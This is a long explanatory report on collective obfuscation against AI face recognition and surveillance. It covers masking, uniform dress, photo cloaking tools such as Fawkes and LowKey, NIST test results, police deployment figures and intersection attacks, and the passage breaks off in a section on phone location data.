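# Collective obfuscation by populations as a check on AI-enabled mass surveillance

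## What collective obfuscation is and how machines identify people

Collective obfuscation is a way of resisting surveillance in which many people hide together. They cover their faces, dress alike, feed false data into databases, or share names, cards and accounts, so that an observer can see the crowd but cannot tell who in it did what. The practice is centuries old, but police forces and governments now use software that picks faces out of video and searches for them among millions of stored photographs. They can also add records from phones, transit passes and number plates.

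On the morning of 30 September 2008, a man in a blue shirt, goggles and a dust mask pepper-sprayed the guard of an armoured car outside a bank in Monroe, Washington, and stole the money. The police arrived and found thirteen men in the area dressed the same way. They had answered an online advertisement that promised maintenance work at the bank's address and told them what to wear. Brunton and Nissenbaum (2015), whose book *Obfuscation* supplied much of the subject's vocabulary, estimate that the police could have ruled out the labourers within minutes, but that the robber needed only those minutes to get away.

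Those thirteen men had not agreed to hide anyone, but protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 deliberately wore face masks to undermine face recognition, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the US scientific academies. Police can store camera footage and search it again years later with better software, so confusing the software for a few minutes may not be enough. How much protection does a crowd of look-alikes still give the people inside it, and for how long?

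### Obfuscation, and why some of it takes a crowd

Brunton and Nissenbaum define obfuscation as the "deliberate addition of ambiguous, confusing, or misleading information" to hamper surveillance and data collection. An obfuscator assumes that the observer will pick up some signal, and adds others to hide the true one. Their plainest example is chaff, the strips of foil-backed paper that aircrews dropped in the Second World War. The strips were cut to half the wavelength of the enemy's radar and filled its screen with echoes that looked like aircraft. They soon fell to the ground, but by then the plane was out of range.

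Some forms of obfuscation work for a single user. One aircraft can drop chaff, and one person can run TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends out fake search queries to hide the real ones. Other forms do nothing for a person acting alone, and may even do harm. Brunton and Nissenbaum point out that someone who wears a mask in an unmasked street is easier to pick out and follow, whereas if a hundred people wear the same mask, it is hard to attribute any act to one of them. Tor, a network that passes internet traffic through volunteers' computers so that a website cannot tell where a request began, also depends on numbers. Any message that leaves a volunteer's computer could plausibly have been relayed for someone else, and the cover improves as more people join. Both masks and Tor protect people by hiding them in a group where an observer cannot tell who acted. Privacy researchers call this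 group the anonymity set.

Some tricks, though, get weaker as more people use them. They work because nobody is looking for them, and wide use gives the observer a reason to look. In collective obfuscation, by contrast, participants expect the observer to notice them, and they rely on being interchangeable.

Participants also have different aims. Brunton and Nissenbaum list six: buying time, providing cover for an action, giving people grounds to deny it, letting institutions use aggregate data without exposing individuals, spoiling the profiles that companies and agencies build, and expressing protest. The Monroe robber wanted only to buy time. A protester who faces arrest months later from stored video needs cover or deniability that lasts, which is much harder to get.

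### Four methods, and open defiance

Masking means covering or altering a face, or a photograph of it, so that the software gets a poor sample or none. It fits the definition awkwardly, because a mask withholds information and adds none. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight*, Brunton distinguished obfuscation from concealment, though he allowed that the line is blurry. He illustrated obfuscation with the children's-book character Waldo hiding among hundreds of other Waldos. On that view, one person wearing a mask is practicing concealment, and masking becomes collective obfuscation when so many people do it that a masked figure could be any of them.

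Uniformity makes people hard to tell apart even when the observer has a clear image. If everyone in a crowd wears the same clothes or carries the same objects, a description such as "blue shirt, goggles, dust mask" fits too many people to identify one of them. Masking and uniformity usually appear together, but either can fail on its own. Someone dressed in black like the rest of the crowd can still be recognized if their face is bare, and a red coat can make a masked person easy to pick out.

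The third method is false data, which participants put into the records an authority consults. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (Laufer and Grupen, 2022) studies callers who tried to spoil a US immigration-crime hotline and distinguishes two ways of doing it. Some false reports deceive the operator, who then acts on them or can no longer tell true reports from false ones. Others only use up the operator's time.

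Shared identities break the link between genuine records and the people they describe. English farm labourers in the uprisings of 1830 acted under the shared name Captain Swing. A modern equivalent is for everyone at a meeting to put their phone's SIM card in a bag and draw one out at random. The phone network still logs every card correctly, but the log no longer shows who is carrying it.

In open mass defiance, people break a rule visibly, in such numbers that the state cannot punish most of them. It conceals nobody, so it does not belong in this group. Defiance and obfuscation are easy to confuse because both depend on numbers and both can be called resistance. *Resistance in the data-driven society* (Milan, 2024), for instance, begins with a list that puts Gandhi's non-cooperation and Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat beside an encrypted network that South African activists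 built in the 1980s. The network hid its users' messages, but Gandhi and Parks acted openly, and their acts would have lost much of their meaning in secret.

Brunton and Nissenbaum discuss the legend that Danish gentiles wore the yellow star so that the German occupiers could not pick out Jews. The story is false for Denmark, but non-Jews in several other countries did wear the star in protest. Wearing it could work as uniformity or as defiance, depending on whether officials could otherwise tell who was Jewish. If officials could tell, it was defiance, and any safety it offered came from their reluctance or inability to punish everyone who wore it.

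### From camera to punishment

On 6 January 2026 the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, scanned faces on the High Street in Ilford for six hours. According to the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the cameras captured an estimated 18,285 faces, which software compared with a watchlist of 16,843 entries. The software raised twelve alerts, and officers made seven arrests. There are eight steps between a face in the street and an arrest, and a method of obfuscation has to interfere with at least one of them.

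The first step in identifying someone is to capture an image or other signal, and its quality limits every later step. In 2013 face recognition failed to identify the Boston Marathon bombers, although government databases held their photographs. The National Academies describe a later test that repeated two such searches against 12 million mugshots. Ten current algorithms ranked the right man first from a street image of one bomber, despite blur and a hidden chin. Every algorithm failed on another image of him, which was blurred, shadowed and taken from above.

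In the detection step, software finds the face, crops it and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network then turns the image into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on large sets of labelled photographs until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people, whatever the lighting or expression.

The comparison step measures how close two templates are and produces a similarity score. This score is not a probability, and each developer uses a different scale. The police in Ilford set their system's threshold at 0.64, while a system tested for the UK Home Office in 2025 uses values in the thousands. A low score may mean that the photographs show two different people, or only that one photograph is of poor quality.

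Verification, or 1:1 matching, compares two samples to check whether they come from the same person. A phone does this when it unlocks for its owner. Identification, or 1:N matching, searches a database for the person who matches a sample. A state needs this when it has a picture of a stranger in a crowd.

In either case somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. A lower threshold produces more false matches, in which the system attributes samples from two different people to one person, and a higher threshold produces more false non-matches, in which it fails to connect two samples of the same person. In the Home Office test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), testers ran 3,513 searches for people whose pictures were among about 180,000 images, and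 the right person came first every time. Any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 gave no errors of either kind. At 2,010, 5 per cent of searches for people who were not in the database returned a match, and at 7,727 the system missed 5 per cent of the people who were. The photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, so accuracy would probably be lower for a masked crowd at night. Masks lower the scores, which makes false non-matches more likely.

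The software produces a list of candidates. A live system like the one in Ilford reports only matches that score above its threshold. Detectives investigating a crime commonly set no threshold and ask for the most similar faces, perhaps fifty, and the software returns fifty even if the person they want isn't in the database.

A human then decides, and people are not very good at it. In an example from the National Academies' review, a reviewer who wrongly accepts a stranger's face 1 per cent of the time has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, chance of making at least one mistake over fifty candidates. This calculation treats every comparison as independent, which real ones are not. The review also cites a test in which 57 forensic face examiners had three months to judge twenty pairs of decent photographs, and only seven got them all right.

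The last step is the sanction, but many correct matches don't lead to one. Of the twelve people the system correctly flagged in Ilford, three faced no action. In Harrow on the same day, it correctly flagged eleven people, and officers arrested four and took no action against six. By October 2025 the force's live cameras had led to more than 1,400 arrests, and more than 1,000 of the people arrested had been charged or cautioned, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

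*SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition by Wenger, Shan and colleagues, reports that operators often add the query photograph to the reference database after a successful match. Later searches for that person then have another photograph to compare against.

### What police records leave out

False matches appear very rare in operational figures. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in London. Eight of the ten involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds, an imbalance the police called statistically insignificant because the sample was so small.

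False non-matches matter more here, but the London deployment table doesn't record them, so nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. The results of a British Transport Police trial are hard to interpret for the same reason. Cameras at London stations scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The system may have missed every wanted person, or no wanted person may have passed through the stations. Only a test with known subjects can distinguish these two cases, so evidence that masks or disguises work has to come mostly from experiments.

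Multimodal identification combines several signals, such as face, gait, clothing, phone location and writing style, so that one covers gaps in another. Brunton and Nissenbaum's *The Fantasy of Opting Out* follows an ordinary city dweller through a morning and lists the data she leaves behind: camera footage from her hallway to the train, a log of her phone's position, and records from her subway pass and office entry badge.

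Suppose a masked marcher leaves a demonstration and the police have no usable image of her face. Software may still recognise her from one camera to the next by her coat or her walk, without knowing who she is. This is called re-identification. If the trail ends at a station gate where she taps a card in her own name, the police can attach that name to every earlier sighting, even though the mask hid her face.

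### Three tests of whether a method keeps pace

Face recognition keeps improving. According to the National Academies, one developer's algorithms roughly halved their error rate every year from 2017, on photographs of people who cooperated with the camera. An obfuscation method that defeated the software of 2019 may therefore do nothing now. A method remains effective to the extent that it still passes one or more of three tests.

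A method passes the naming test if it lowers the chance that the state can correctly name a participant, compared with the same person in the same place without the method. Balsa (2023), in *Privacy engineering through obfuscation*, sets a sensible standard for such comparisons, which is to measure how often an adversary succeeds when they know exactly what the tool does and try to undo it. Many protective tools are designed for a narrower threat. Wenger and colleagues note that designers usually assume a system that operates at scale and isn't looking for a particular person, because an agency that is has more efficient ways of finding her.

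A method passes the cost test if it makes the state use more officer hours, equipment or time for each person it identifies. A method can pass this test and still fail the naming test. For example, if police can eventually identify every masked marcher, but a detective needs a week to track each person's coat from one camera to the next, the state will have to choose whom to pursue. The gain may be temporary, since software can take over the detective's work.

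The punishment test is whether fewer participants are arrested, imprisoned, fined or fired, and whether the penalties are lighter. Penalties for the method itself count, because a mask that prevents identification doesn't protect its wearer from an officer who can arrest people for wearing masks. This is the only one of the three tests that open defiance can pass, since a crowd with bare faces may exceed the state's enforcement capacity, the number of identified people it can punish in a given period. It is also the hardest to measure. An experimenter can photograph the same volunteers with and without masks, but no one can rerun a protest to see how many people would have gone to prison had they shown their faces.

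## Covering faces and altering photographs

In the spring of 2020, a few months after Hong Kong banned masks at protests, people across much of the world began wearing masks because of COVID-19. This was close to a natural experiment in collective masking, since a mask no longer made its wearer stand out. But it also gave face recognition companies a strong reason to make their products work on masked faces, because people at their customers' airports and offices were now wearing masks.

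### What the pandemic tests found

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs an ongoing test of face recognition software. In July 2020 it published results for 89 commercial algorithms written before the pandemic. The testers digitally added masks, in nine variants, to about 6 million photographs from earlier tests, and had each algorithm compare a masked picture with an unmasked picture of the same person. The test therefore measured verification rather than identification.

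The most accurate algorithms failed to match an unmasked person to their own photograph about 0.3 per cent of the time. Masks raised that failure rate to about 5 per cent, and to between 20 and 50 per cent for many otherwise competent algorithms. Some could not extract enough of a masked face to make a template. False matches, in which the software mistakes one person for another, stayed level or fell slightly.

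Masks affected some products far more than others. NIST (2020) later contrasted a strong pre-pandemic algorithm, whose failure rate rose from 0.4 to 2.4 per cent, with a typical one, whose rate rose from 1 to 43 per cent. In the summer of 2020, how well a mask protected someone therefore depended heavily on which software the police had bought, which the wearer could not know.

By November, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) had added 65 newer algorithms in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*. They drew masks on webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States and compared these with good portraits from immigration applications. They set each algorithm's threshold so that no more than 1 in 100,000 comparisons between strangers produced a match. The best algorithms now failed on 2.4 to 5 per cent of masked travellers, about the same failure rate as the best algorithms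 had on unmasked faces in mid-2017, a little over three years earlier.

Some developers had cut their failures tenfold within months, but the median failure rate was only about 25 per cent below the pre-pandemic median. Several algorithms that did very well on bare faces still failed on 10 to 40 per cent of masked ones.

Recognition of masked faces kept improving. By December 2023, the best failure rate was 0.60 per cent on masked faces and 0.13 per cent on bare ones, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's summary of NIST's running results. These rates were also measured at a stricter setting, which allowed one false match per million comparisons. Masks still multiplied failures more than fourfold, but a state could easily tolerate missing six people in a thousand. A mask over the nose and mouth now barely passes the naming test on photographs of this kind, where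 the subject faces the camera and a good portrait is on file.

### How software reads a covered face

A mask leaves the eyes, brows and forehead visible, and developers have learned to identify people more accurately from those features. One way is to draw masks on labelled photographs, as NIST did for its tests, and train the network to produce similar templates for masked and unmasked photographs of the same person. The network learns to give less weight to the mouth and chin.

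Another way is to treat masked faces separately. Ngan and colleagues sketch a system that first checks whether a face is masked. The software makes a template of the region around the eyes for every face, and a second template of the whole face if there is no mask. It compares whole-face templates when both faces are unmasked, and eye templates otherwise. The existing database of unmasked passport or custody photographs therefore remains useful, because the software can make an eye template from each photograph.

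Researchers are still refining this approach. *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026) describes a network that concentrates on the eye region and adjusts its match threshold to how much of the face is covered. The paper presents eight correct matches, including one of a masked child in glasses and a cap. The researchers selected these examples, so they show that such matches are possible but give little evidence of how often the network succeeds.

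Covering more of the face still makes recognition less accurate, because hidden skin carries no information. Ngan and colleagues measured this with masks of three heights. For the median newer algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied failures by about 6, a normally worn one by about 20, and one reaching almost to the eyes by about 30. Wide masks produced about one and a half times as many failures as rounder ones. Many algorithms also did worse with black and red masks than with white and light-blue ones, and researchers at NIST could not explain why. But the best algorithms matched about 95 per cent of people wearing the tallest masks, which hid around 70 per cent of the face.

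*Mind the Gap* (2026) found the same pattern in a harder task, matching photographs to sketches. Every method it compared lost accuracy as researchers placed larger blank patches over the faces. Ngan and colleagues did not study glasses or protective eyewear, so the NIST tests don't show what happens when the eyes are covered too. A system that already relies on the eye region has little left to use when someone covers that as well, and would have to turn to other signals, such as the way the person walks.

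All of this concerns matching one masked face to one bare photograph, where it makes no difference how many other people are masked. The number matters when both pictures show masks. Ngan and colleagues found that most algorithms then wrongly matched strangers 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* notes that a stranger is therefore far more likely to unlock a phone whose owner enrolled while wearing a mask. In a crowd, the software confuses masked people with one another. If the police try to follow a marcher from one camera to the next by face, or store a masked picture as a reference for later searches, the other masked people nearby become plausible false matches. Together they form the kind of anonymity set that collective obfuscation aims to create.

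This effect is fragile. In 2020, two of the algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, already kept their false matches roughly constant regardless of which pictures were masked. Masks also confuse the software only if they look alike. Ngan and colleagues mention a suggestion they had received, and did not want to encourage, that always wearing the same patterned mask would make a person easier to identify.

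### From the passport gate to the street

The US Department of Homeland Security tested people wearing real masks, which don't fit as perfectly as drawn ones. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* describes the department's 2020 trial, in which 582 volunteers walked up one at a time, with and without masks, in conditions roughly like an airport's. Combinations of six camera systems and 13 matching systems tried to identify them. The median combination identified about 93 per cent of people without masks and 77 per cent with them, while the best identified close to 100 per cent without masks and 96 per cent with them, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%*. A year later the average was 95 per cent without masks and 86 per cent with them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS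 biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*.

These volunteers were cooperating, whereas street cameras film people from above, in poor light, half-hidden behind each other and looking elsewhere. Two recent British evaluations suggest that such conditions can matter more than a mask. Both concern the Corsight software that Essex police use. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers replayed video from 2022 in which 401 recruits had walked through crowds in London and Cardiff, several in sunhats and sunglasses. At a threshold of 55, the software picked out the recruits on 89 per cent of their walks, with rates ranging from 84 to 93 per cent depending on the place and the day.

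Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a live trial by University of Cambridge researchers in which 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. At the same threshold of 55, the system identified only 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The two evaluations differ by nearly 40 percentage points, more than twice the drop that masks caused in the median system's performance in the American trial of 2020.

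Neither evaluation was designed to test masks. NIST's 0.60 per cent describes a traveller looking into a webcam, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a demonstration. The figure for a masked marcher filmed from a van must be far higher, since the same kind of system can miss half of the people it is looking for even when nobody is trying to hide.

### Fifty listed people in a crowd of 100,000

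An invented example shows how a lower detection rate affects police work. Suppose that cameras scan 100,000 faces during a march, that 50 of them belong to people on a watchlist, and that the software raises a false alert for 1 in every 1,000 people who are not on the list. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives this rate as the national limit, which a British force should stay below. Suppose also that masks reduce the share of listed people the system detects from 95 per cent to 60 per cent. This is a steeper fall than the average system showed in the American trials, to allow for street conditions and fuller covering.

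| | Without masks | With masks |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people detected (true alerts) | 47.5 | 30 |
| Listed people missed | 2.5 | 20 |
| False alerts | about 100 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 32% | 23% |
| Alerts to check per listed person found | 3.1 | 4.3 |

The false alerts come from the 99,950 people who are not on the list, so their number stays at about 100 even if masks make listed people harder to detect. If anything, masks would reduce false alerts a little, as they did in NIST's tests. Most alerts are wrong even when faces are bare, because so few people in the crowd are on the list. With masks, officers check about 40 per cent more alerts for each listed person they find, which is a modest pass on the cost test. The larger effect is that the system misses twenty listed people instead of two or three.

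A rate of 1 in 1,000 is an upper limit, and actual systems produce far fewer false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory estimates that the Corsight software, with a watchlist of 18,000, gives one false alert per 5,700 passers-by. That would produce about 18 false alerts in the example, and 73 per cent of alerts would be true without masks and 63 per cent with them. Police records show even better results. The 16 deployments that Essex Police list on their website covered about 281,000 faces and produced 145 alerts. The force recorded none of these as incorrect, although it says it has had four false alerts over a longer period. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts 2,067 true alerts among the 2,077 that the Metropolitan Police received in 2024–25. At rates like these, masks would barely change the share of alerts that are true. Nearly all of their effect would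 be to make the system miss more people on the watchlist, and the police records don't count those misses.

The police can try to catch those people by lowering the threshold. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, lowering it from 55 to 45 raised detection from 89 to 94 per cent and increased false alerts about sevenfold. In the example, that would find two more listed people and produce about a hundred more false alerts. The scientific adviser whom Essex Police consulted told them not to go below 50 without an exceptional operational need, and British guidance treats wrongly stopping a passer-by as a serious harm. A government that does not mind stopping a few hundred innocent people at a demonstration can choose a much lower threshold, and masks will then protect fewer of its opponents. The threshold also matters less after the event, when detectives search stored footage and look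 through a list of the fifty closest faces. They will find a masked suspect if the suspect's lower score is still high enough to make the list.

### Lasers, umbrellas, paint and patterned clothes

Some methods act on the camera itself. A laser shone into a lens can swamp the sensor, and protesters in Hong Kong pointed lasers at cameras in 2019. Wenger and colleagues also list covering cameras with fabric or stickers. People can also block a camera's view with an umbrella, at least if the camera is above the crowd. In late 2020 a Chinese artist used a map of street cameras to guide people past them, telling them where to turn their heads and bodies.

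Unlike a mask, one laser or a few umbrellas can protect everyone in a camera's view, including people who have done nothing to hide. And if the camera never records a usable face, better software cannot recover one from the footage later, whereas it might identify a masked person from the eyes. But the protection lasts only while someone keeps aiming the laser or holding up the umbrellas, and it doesn't stop a second camera at street level or an officer with a phone. The person with the laser is also conspicuous. It would be very hard to measure how many identifications these tactics prevent in a real crowd, because researchers would have to count people whom no camera saw.

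Patterned clothing and make-up are meant to fool the software by exploiting a weakness of neural networks. Certain patterns, which a computer can find by trial and adjustment, push a network towards a wrong answer, even though a person sees only a bold design. In 2020 two research groups printed such patterns on T-shirts to stop software from detecting the wearer. Others have tried spectacle frames, stickers on hats, and infrared light projected onto the face.

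Most of this work has not been tested in conditions like those of police surveillance. Wenger and colleagues list 30 tools, of which developers had tested only 12 against any recognition system in actual use. Seven of the 30 required full knowledge of the target system, which a protester will not have. The groups that designed patterned T-shirts tested them on YOLOv2, an early object detector, and a pattern tuned to one network may have little effect on another.

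Face paint designed to defeat one face-recognition network can be much less effective in practice. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a single pattern of stripes or chevrons that would work on any face, so that people could copy it without expert help. A program varied the pattern's width, angle and colours to make the template of the painted face as different as possible from that of the bare face. The researchers then tested the pattern on other networks. With free choice of colours, chevrons tuned on an older network called FaceNet reduced its accuracy to 0.6 per cent, but a larger network was still 58 per cent accurate and a transformer, a newer type of network, was 36 per cent accurate. With restricted colours, the corresponding pattern reduced FaceNet's accuracy to 4 per cent, while the other two networks were 83 and 71 per cent accurate.

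Those figures come from digitally overlaid paint. The researchers then painted three patterns on 20 people and took 1,120 photographs. The larger models stayed above 90 per cent accuracy on these real faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations overstate the protection, but think the simulations rank patterns and networks in roughly the right order. Real paint smudges, faces move, and light changes between pictures. Against current software, this kind of paint protects anonymity much less well than cloth that hides the skin. People can also easily remember a painted face, unless many others wear the same design.

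### Cloaking photographs

Many of the labelled pictures in face databases come from the internet. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police, collected over 3 billion images from social media and other sites without asking anyone. Image cloaking is meant to spoil these reference pictures before anyone collects them.

Fawkes, which researchers released in 2020, makes small changes to the pixels of a photograph before its owner posts it. The picture looks almost the same to a friend, but the template computed from it is very different from the correct one. A company that collects the picture therefore stores the wrong template under the right name. When a camera later photographs the person in the street, the unaltered image produces the correct template, which does not match the stored one. LowKey, from 2021, uses the same idea but is designed for systems that look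 up the nearest templates in a database, whereas Fawkes is designed for systems in which the operator trains a further layer of software to sort templates by name.

Both tools can protect someone who uses them alone, but a third, FoggySight, needs many users. They alter their own photographs so that their templates resemble those of the person they want to protect. If enough of them do this, a search for that person returns a list of other people's names without the right one. FoggySight is closer to collective obfuscation in the strict sense than wearing a mask is, because it adds misleading information and depends on other people to do so. Wenger and colleagues record that its developers tried it on one commercial system, Microsoft's Azure.

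All three are limited against a state, largely regardless of how clever the changes are, because governments do not need social media to get labelled faces. The FBI can search driving licence photographs, and China's Skynet surveillance system draws on national identity photographs, as Wenger and colleagues note. People cannot cloak these official photographs, and one uncloaked passport photograph is enough to undo the protection. Cloaking could still hinder a private company, a stalker, or a police force that relies on a company like Clearview.

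Even where the only pictures are online ones, cloaking can stop working over time, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explain in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, a reply to Fawkes and LowKey. Once a user publishes an altered photograph, a scraper may copy it, and the user can never improve the alteration in that copy. The operator of the recognition system can keep the copy and change the software as often as they like, so the cloak has to work against every future system to keep protecting the user.

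Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed two ways a facial recognition operator can identify people in cloaked photographs, which have been altered to prevent this. An operator who knows nothing about cloaking can wait for others to develop better networks, which may recognise the people in old cloaked photographs. An operator who knows about it can download the public cloaking tool, apply it to many photographs of known people, and train a network on the results. The researchers also found that an operator can detect which photographs are cloaked. They conclude that this differs from the usual arms race in computer security, where a defender who loses one round can improve the defence for the next, because people cannot change the photographs that a company has already copied.

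A similar argument applies less strongly to stored video of masked crowds. Police can run new software over old footage, and the NIST results show how fast software for masked faces improved. But a mask keeps the covered part of the face out of the recording, so later software can only make better use of the eyes and forehead. A cloaked photograph still contains the whole face under a slight distortion, and a network that learns to ignore the distortion can use all of it.

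Newer filters do better in their makers' own tests. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *AuraMask*, gave up on invisible changes and built filters that look like the ones people already use on Instagram. In one test, they used three openly available recognition networks to compare each photograph with its own filtered version, which is about the hardest case for a filter. Fawkes at its strongest setting left 86 per cent of pairs still matching on one network, nearly 100 per cent on another and 52 per cent on the third. LowKey left 97, 97 and 47 per cent. A black-and-white AuraMask filter called Moon left 1, 8 and 10 per cent, even though it had not been trained on the third network.

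That version of Moon was trained against two networks at once. A version trained against only one brought that network down to 1 per cent but left the other two at almost 100 per cent and 87 per cent. Face paint showed the same pattern, with strong protection against the software the designer had used and unreliable protection against other software. On a test with different photographs of the same person, which is closer to ordinary use, the stronger AuraMask filters protected better than Fawkes but only as well as LowKey. None of the networks was a commercial or police system.

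Lagogiannis and colleagues also found that much of the protection disappeared when both pictures carried the same filter. If everyone used the Moon filter, a company that held one filtered picture of a person could match it to another. Mixing filters kept more of the protection, so people who want to hide together with photo filters would do better to vary them. Masks work the opposite way, since most algorithms in NIST's tests had trouble telling strangers apart when both people were masked.

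Fawkes has been downloaded nearly a million times, according to Lagogiannis and colleagues, but few people regularly use such filters on the photographs they share, partly because the changes are visible and unflattering. In their survey of 630 people, participants rated Moon well above both Fawkes and LowKey. However, the survey used the versions trained against a single network, which protect least.

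These results do not answer the objection from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, since a 2026 filter will be at the same disadvantage against the networks of 2030 as Fawkes was against those of 2022. Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that obfuscation may only delay identification. A delay may be enough for somebody who wants to stop a stranger from looking them up this year, but it is much less useful to a protester whose photograph a company has already copied and whose government is willing to wait.

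## Dressing alike, and what body, gait and phones still give away

A mask hides the face, but a street camera also films a person's height, build, clothes, bag and walk, and the phone in their pocket keeps contacting the network. People who dress alike are trying to make the visible clues useless to an observer. How well this works depends on how many other people an observer could confuse each of them with, and how quickly other clues reduce that number.

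### Counting a crowd in bits

Suppose a video shows someone in a crowd of 100,000 breaking a window, and the police have no reason to suspect one marcher more than another. If each yes-or-no question they answer halves the number of candidates, they need about 16.6 answers to identify the person. Each halving is one bit, so a person hidden among N equally likely people has log₂(N) bits of anonymity. If one marcher in eight is as tall as the person in the video, height removes three bits and leaves 12,500 candidates. If one in 500 carries a red rucksack like the one in the video, and tall and short people are equally likely to carry one, the rucksack removes about nine more bits and leaves 25.

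Dressing alike makes clues like the rucksack worthless. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, use a measure called correctness, or κ. It is the average chance of naming the right person when the observer can only guess among people who look the same:

κ = (1/n) × Σ 1/|S(x)|

Here n is the number of people, and |S(x)| is the number who share person x's visible features. Each member of a group of four contributes a quarter, so every group adds up to one. κ therefore equals the number of distinguishable groups divided by the number of people. If 100,000 marchers wear 20,000 distinguishable outfits, and the police have a list of who wore what, they will name the right person 20 per cent of the time. If everyone dresses the same, they will be right once in 100,000.

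An average like this can hide how exposed a few people are. If 99,900 marchers wear black and 100 wear white jackets, κ is still only 2 in 100,000, but anyone in white has 6.6 bits of anonymity while the others have 16.6. Rocher and colleagues make a similar criticism of the popular rule that 33 bits of information are enough to identify anyone on Earth, which assumes that all combinations of traits are equally common. In their model, data averaging 40 bits could identify 99 per cent of the world's population or only 45 per cent, depending on how unevenly people share the traits.

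Real clues are also noisy. An estimate of height may be wrong, and gait software may give a stranger a high score. The usual method is to compare how often the clue would turn up if the suspect were the right person with how often it would if the suspect were some other marcher. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits the clue supplies. If the clues are independent, the ratios multiply and the bits add, so evidence from cameras, gait software and a phone network can go into a single total. The figures in this example are invented.

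| Evidence about one suspect | Chance if guilty | Chance if some other marcher | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height and build fit the video | 95% | 12.5% | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Wore black and a mask | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Phone was at the march | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Gait software reports a match | 60% | 2% | 30 | 4.9 |
| Phone was near a side street when the figure left by it | 80% | 0.5% | 160 | 7.3 |

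The clues total about 15 bits, which puts the chance that the suspect broke the window at 27 per cent. That is too low to convict anyone but enough to justify a visit from the police. Without the last clue, the chance would be about 1 in 440. The black clothes and the phone's presence at the march add nothing, because they fit the other marchers equally well.

The sum is too high if the clues overlap. For instance, tall people tend to have long strides, so gait software partly measures height again.

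### The intersection attack

Someone who is well hidden at one march can become much easier to find by going to several. Suppose a masked person carries the same home-made banner at a march and three later events, and the police have a list of everyone present at each. If each later event draws an independent tenth of the original crowd, the number of people on every list falls from 100,000 to 10,000, then 1,000, then about 100. Each later event removes 3.3 bits of the person's anonymity, and two more would leave roughly one candidate.

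Computer scientists call this an intersection attack. *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services* (2026) writes the candidates left after t observations as

I_t = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ A_t

where each A is the set of people present on one occasion. The set can only shrink or stay the same, and it always contains the person the observer wants.

In *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks*, Wolinsky, Syta and Ford (2013) imagine Alice, a blogger who exposes corruption in her city under a pseudonym and connects only through Tor. An administrator at the local internet provider cannot break Tor, but she can see when each post appears and check which customers were online. Thousands may be online at any one time, but every customer except Alice will sooner or later be offline when a post appears. The researchers note that a similar comparison of hotel guest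 lists, internet addresses and email accounts exposed the people in the Petraeus–Broadwell scandal, which ended the career of a CIA director.

The attack needs something that connects the occasions, as Alice's pseudonym connects her posts and the banner connects the marches. If the police know only that somebody broke a window at the first march, they can't use lists from later marches to work out who it was. Uniform clothing therefore helps against this attack if it removes whatever would let an observer recognise the same figure again.

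The banner's owner is also harder to identify if many other people keep coming. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 people attend every event, and that enough of the others turn up at random to bring each attendance to 10,000, as before. The list of possible owners falls to 10,000 after the first later event, about 5,260 after the second and about 5,010 after the third. It cannot fall below 5,000, however many attendance lists the police collect, because the people who attend every event have identical attendance records. After the third event, the owner keeps 12.3 bits of anonymity, compared with 6.6 when attendance was random, although each crowd was the same size.

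Wolinsky and colleagues built an anonymous messaging system, Buddies, on this principle. It simulates the attack on its own users and delays a message if too few of the other regular users are online. In its strictest form, the system would carry messages only when every member was online, which would make it almost unusable. No rule can protect the one remaining user if everyone else leaves for good.

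Absences are evidence too. Suppose only A or B could own the banner, and its owner leaves it at home half the time. If A attends five marches that B misses, and nobody sees the banner at any of them, the chance that A owns it falls from 50 to 3 per cent.

### Phones

Mobile networks routinely produce attendance lists, because they log which antenna each phone uses. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of location data for 1.5 million people, recorded hourly and to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

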